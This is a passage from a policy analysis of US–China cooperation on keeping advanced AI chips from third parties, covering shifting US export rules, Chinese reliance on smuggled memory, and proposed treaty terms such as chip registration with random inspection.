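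Beijing cannot rely on the chips that the United States still sells it, because American policy changes so often. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and it reversed the decision within three months. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the stronger H200. In November it restricted what Chinese companies may rent abroad, and formally scrapped a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales that it had never enforced. Policy on AI models has changed abruptly too. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two new Anthropic models, then lifted the order for one, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount.

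Chinese buyers have responded by ordering less. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that there was "a paucity of orders" because Chinese companies were trying to build their own. If he is right, offering more H200s would do little to win China's cooperation. Beijing probably cares more about memory and chipmaking equipment, which limit China's own chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

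That shortage gives Beijing a conflict of interest. Epoch AI believes that part of Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026 uses smuggled memory. A general crackdown on chip smuggling would hurt a company the Chinese government depends on. To avoid that, Beijing would have to pursue brokers who send chips to Iran while sparing those who bring memory to Shenzhen, and some brokers may do both.

The United States is also a doubtful partner in joint denial. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue with China must not drift towards global governance, and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. He might well see a joint body that tracked American chips as such a scheme.

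China's fear of AI misuse gives it a reason to help keep chips from non-state attackers, but a much weaker reason to help keep them from states. Beijing has no obvious reason to fear an Iranian data centre, and selling chips to one would bring money and influence. North Korea falls between these two cases, because its hackers could use AI to steal more, but Xi wants good relations with Kim Jong Un.

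### Terms that would need less trust

An agreement can rely less on goodwill if it makes cheating easier to see and more expensive. The five terms below are inferred from the sanctions record. Several of them appear in proposals for AI treaties, but no source connects them to China's conduct over North Korea and Iran.

| Term | Failure in the sanctions record |
|---|---|
| A named list of targets | China and the West disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran exist, and each state interprets the catch-all clause for itself |
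| Narrow scope | Broad trade bans hurt China's north-east and gave local officials a reason to look away |
| Registration of chips | Ships changed their identity, and Beijing told investigators that it needed registration numbers |
| Matching duties | China could point to broken Western promises when it rejected the return of the Iran sanctions |
| A penalty for lapses | China lost nothing when it tolerated violations or denied that a ban applied |

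A list of named targets would help most at the start, because officials could not then claim that it was unclear who was covered. It would have to include companies as well as countries. The American rule on rented computing offers a model, because its coverage depends on where a customer is headquartered and who owns it, as well as where the chips are. The list could not settle the disagreement over Iran, but it would force both governments to reveal that disagreement before signing rather than discover it ten years later, as happened with snapback.

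A **narrow scope** would suit both sides. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, wants cooperation limited to high-risk issues and says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". An agreement could cover only clusters above a certain size. The American limit, equal to about 760 H100s, would not affect universities and hospitals in most countries. But the leakage example shows that a narrow agreement that can keep a state from training a leading model still cannot stop a small group from running one.

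**Registration** is the measure most likely to work better for chips than any measure has for coal. Factories could record each chip's serial number before shipping it, and inspectors could then detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose again that 0.5% of a million registered chips have gone missing. If inspectors asked to see 600 chips chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. If only 0.1% were missing, they would need to ask for about 3,000 to have the same chance. Inspectors could check either number in a few visits a year.

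Random checks have limits too. Owners could claim that a missing chip had broken and been scrapped, so the rules would have to require them to keep or surrender broken chips. The register would also miss many chips at first, because China already has a large stock of foreign chips and anyone who registered a smuggled one would be admitting to an offence under American law. An amnesty for chips declared in the first year would help, though Congress would probably object. Huawei may also not want inspectors to work out how many of its chips contain smuggled memory.

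Matching duties would answer the complaint that China has to enforce rules set by America. They would also fall more heavily on the United States, which has most of the computing power. It would have to open the records of Nvidia's distributors and American cloud companies to the same checks that Huawei faced. At present, its new rule instead exempts companies headquartered in America from the licence for five countries with a high risk of diversion, as long as they file monthly reports. If the United States refused equal inspection, China would have a fair reason to refuse too, and an excuse for later lapses.

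The **penalty** is the hardest term to design. It must deprive China of something it wants, yet be small enough that Washington would impose it. Stopping H200 sales would do little harm if Chinese companies are not buying the chips. Chang's proposed sanctions on all Chinese banks would probably end the agreement. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and new licence requirements, and Washington could apply measures of that sort in stages. China could respond to any of these measures by tightening rare-earth licences.

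Short renewals might work better than threats. The two governments already extend parts of their trade truce a few months at a time, and a chip agreement could do the same with access that each side values, such as certain memory chips for China and rare-earth licences for the United States. Access would continue for another six months if the random checks were clean and lapse by default if they were not, so nobody would have to vote for a punishment. But a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs could stop a renewal as easily as missing chips could. To prevent that, the agreement would have to make the checks the only ground for refusing renewal, and both governments have a long record of finding other grounds.
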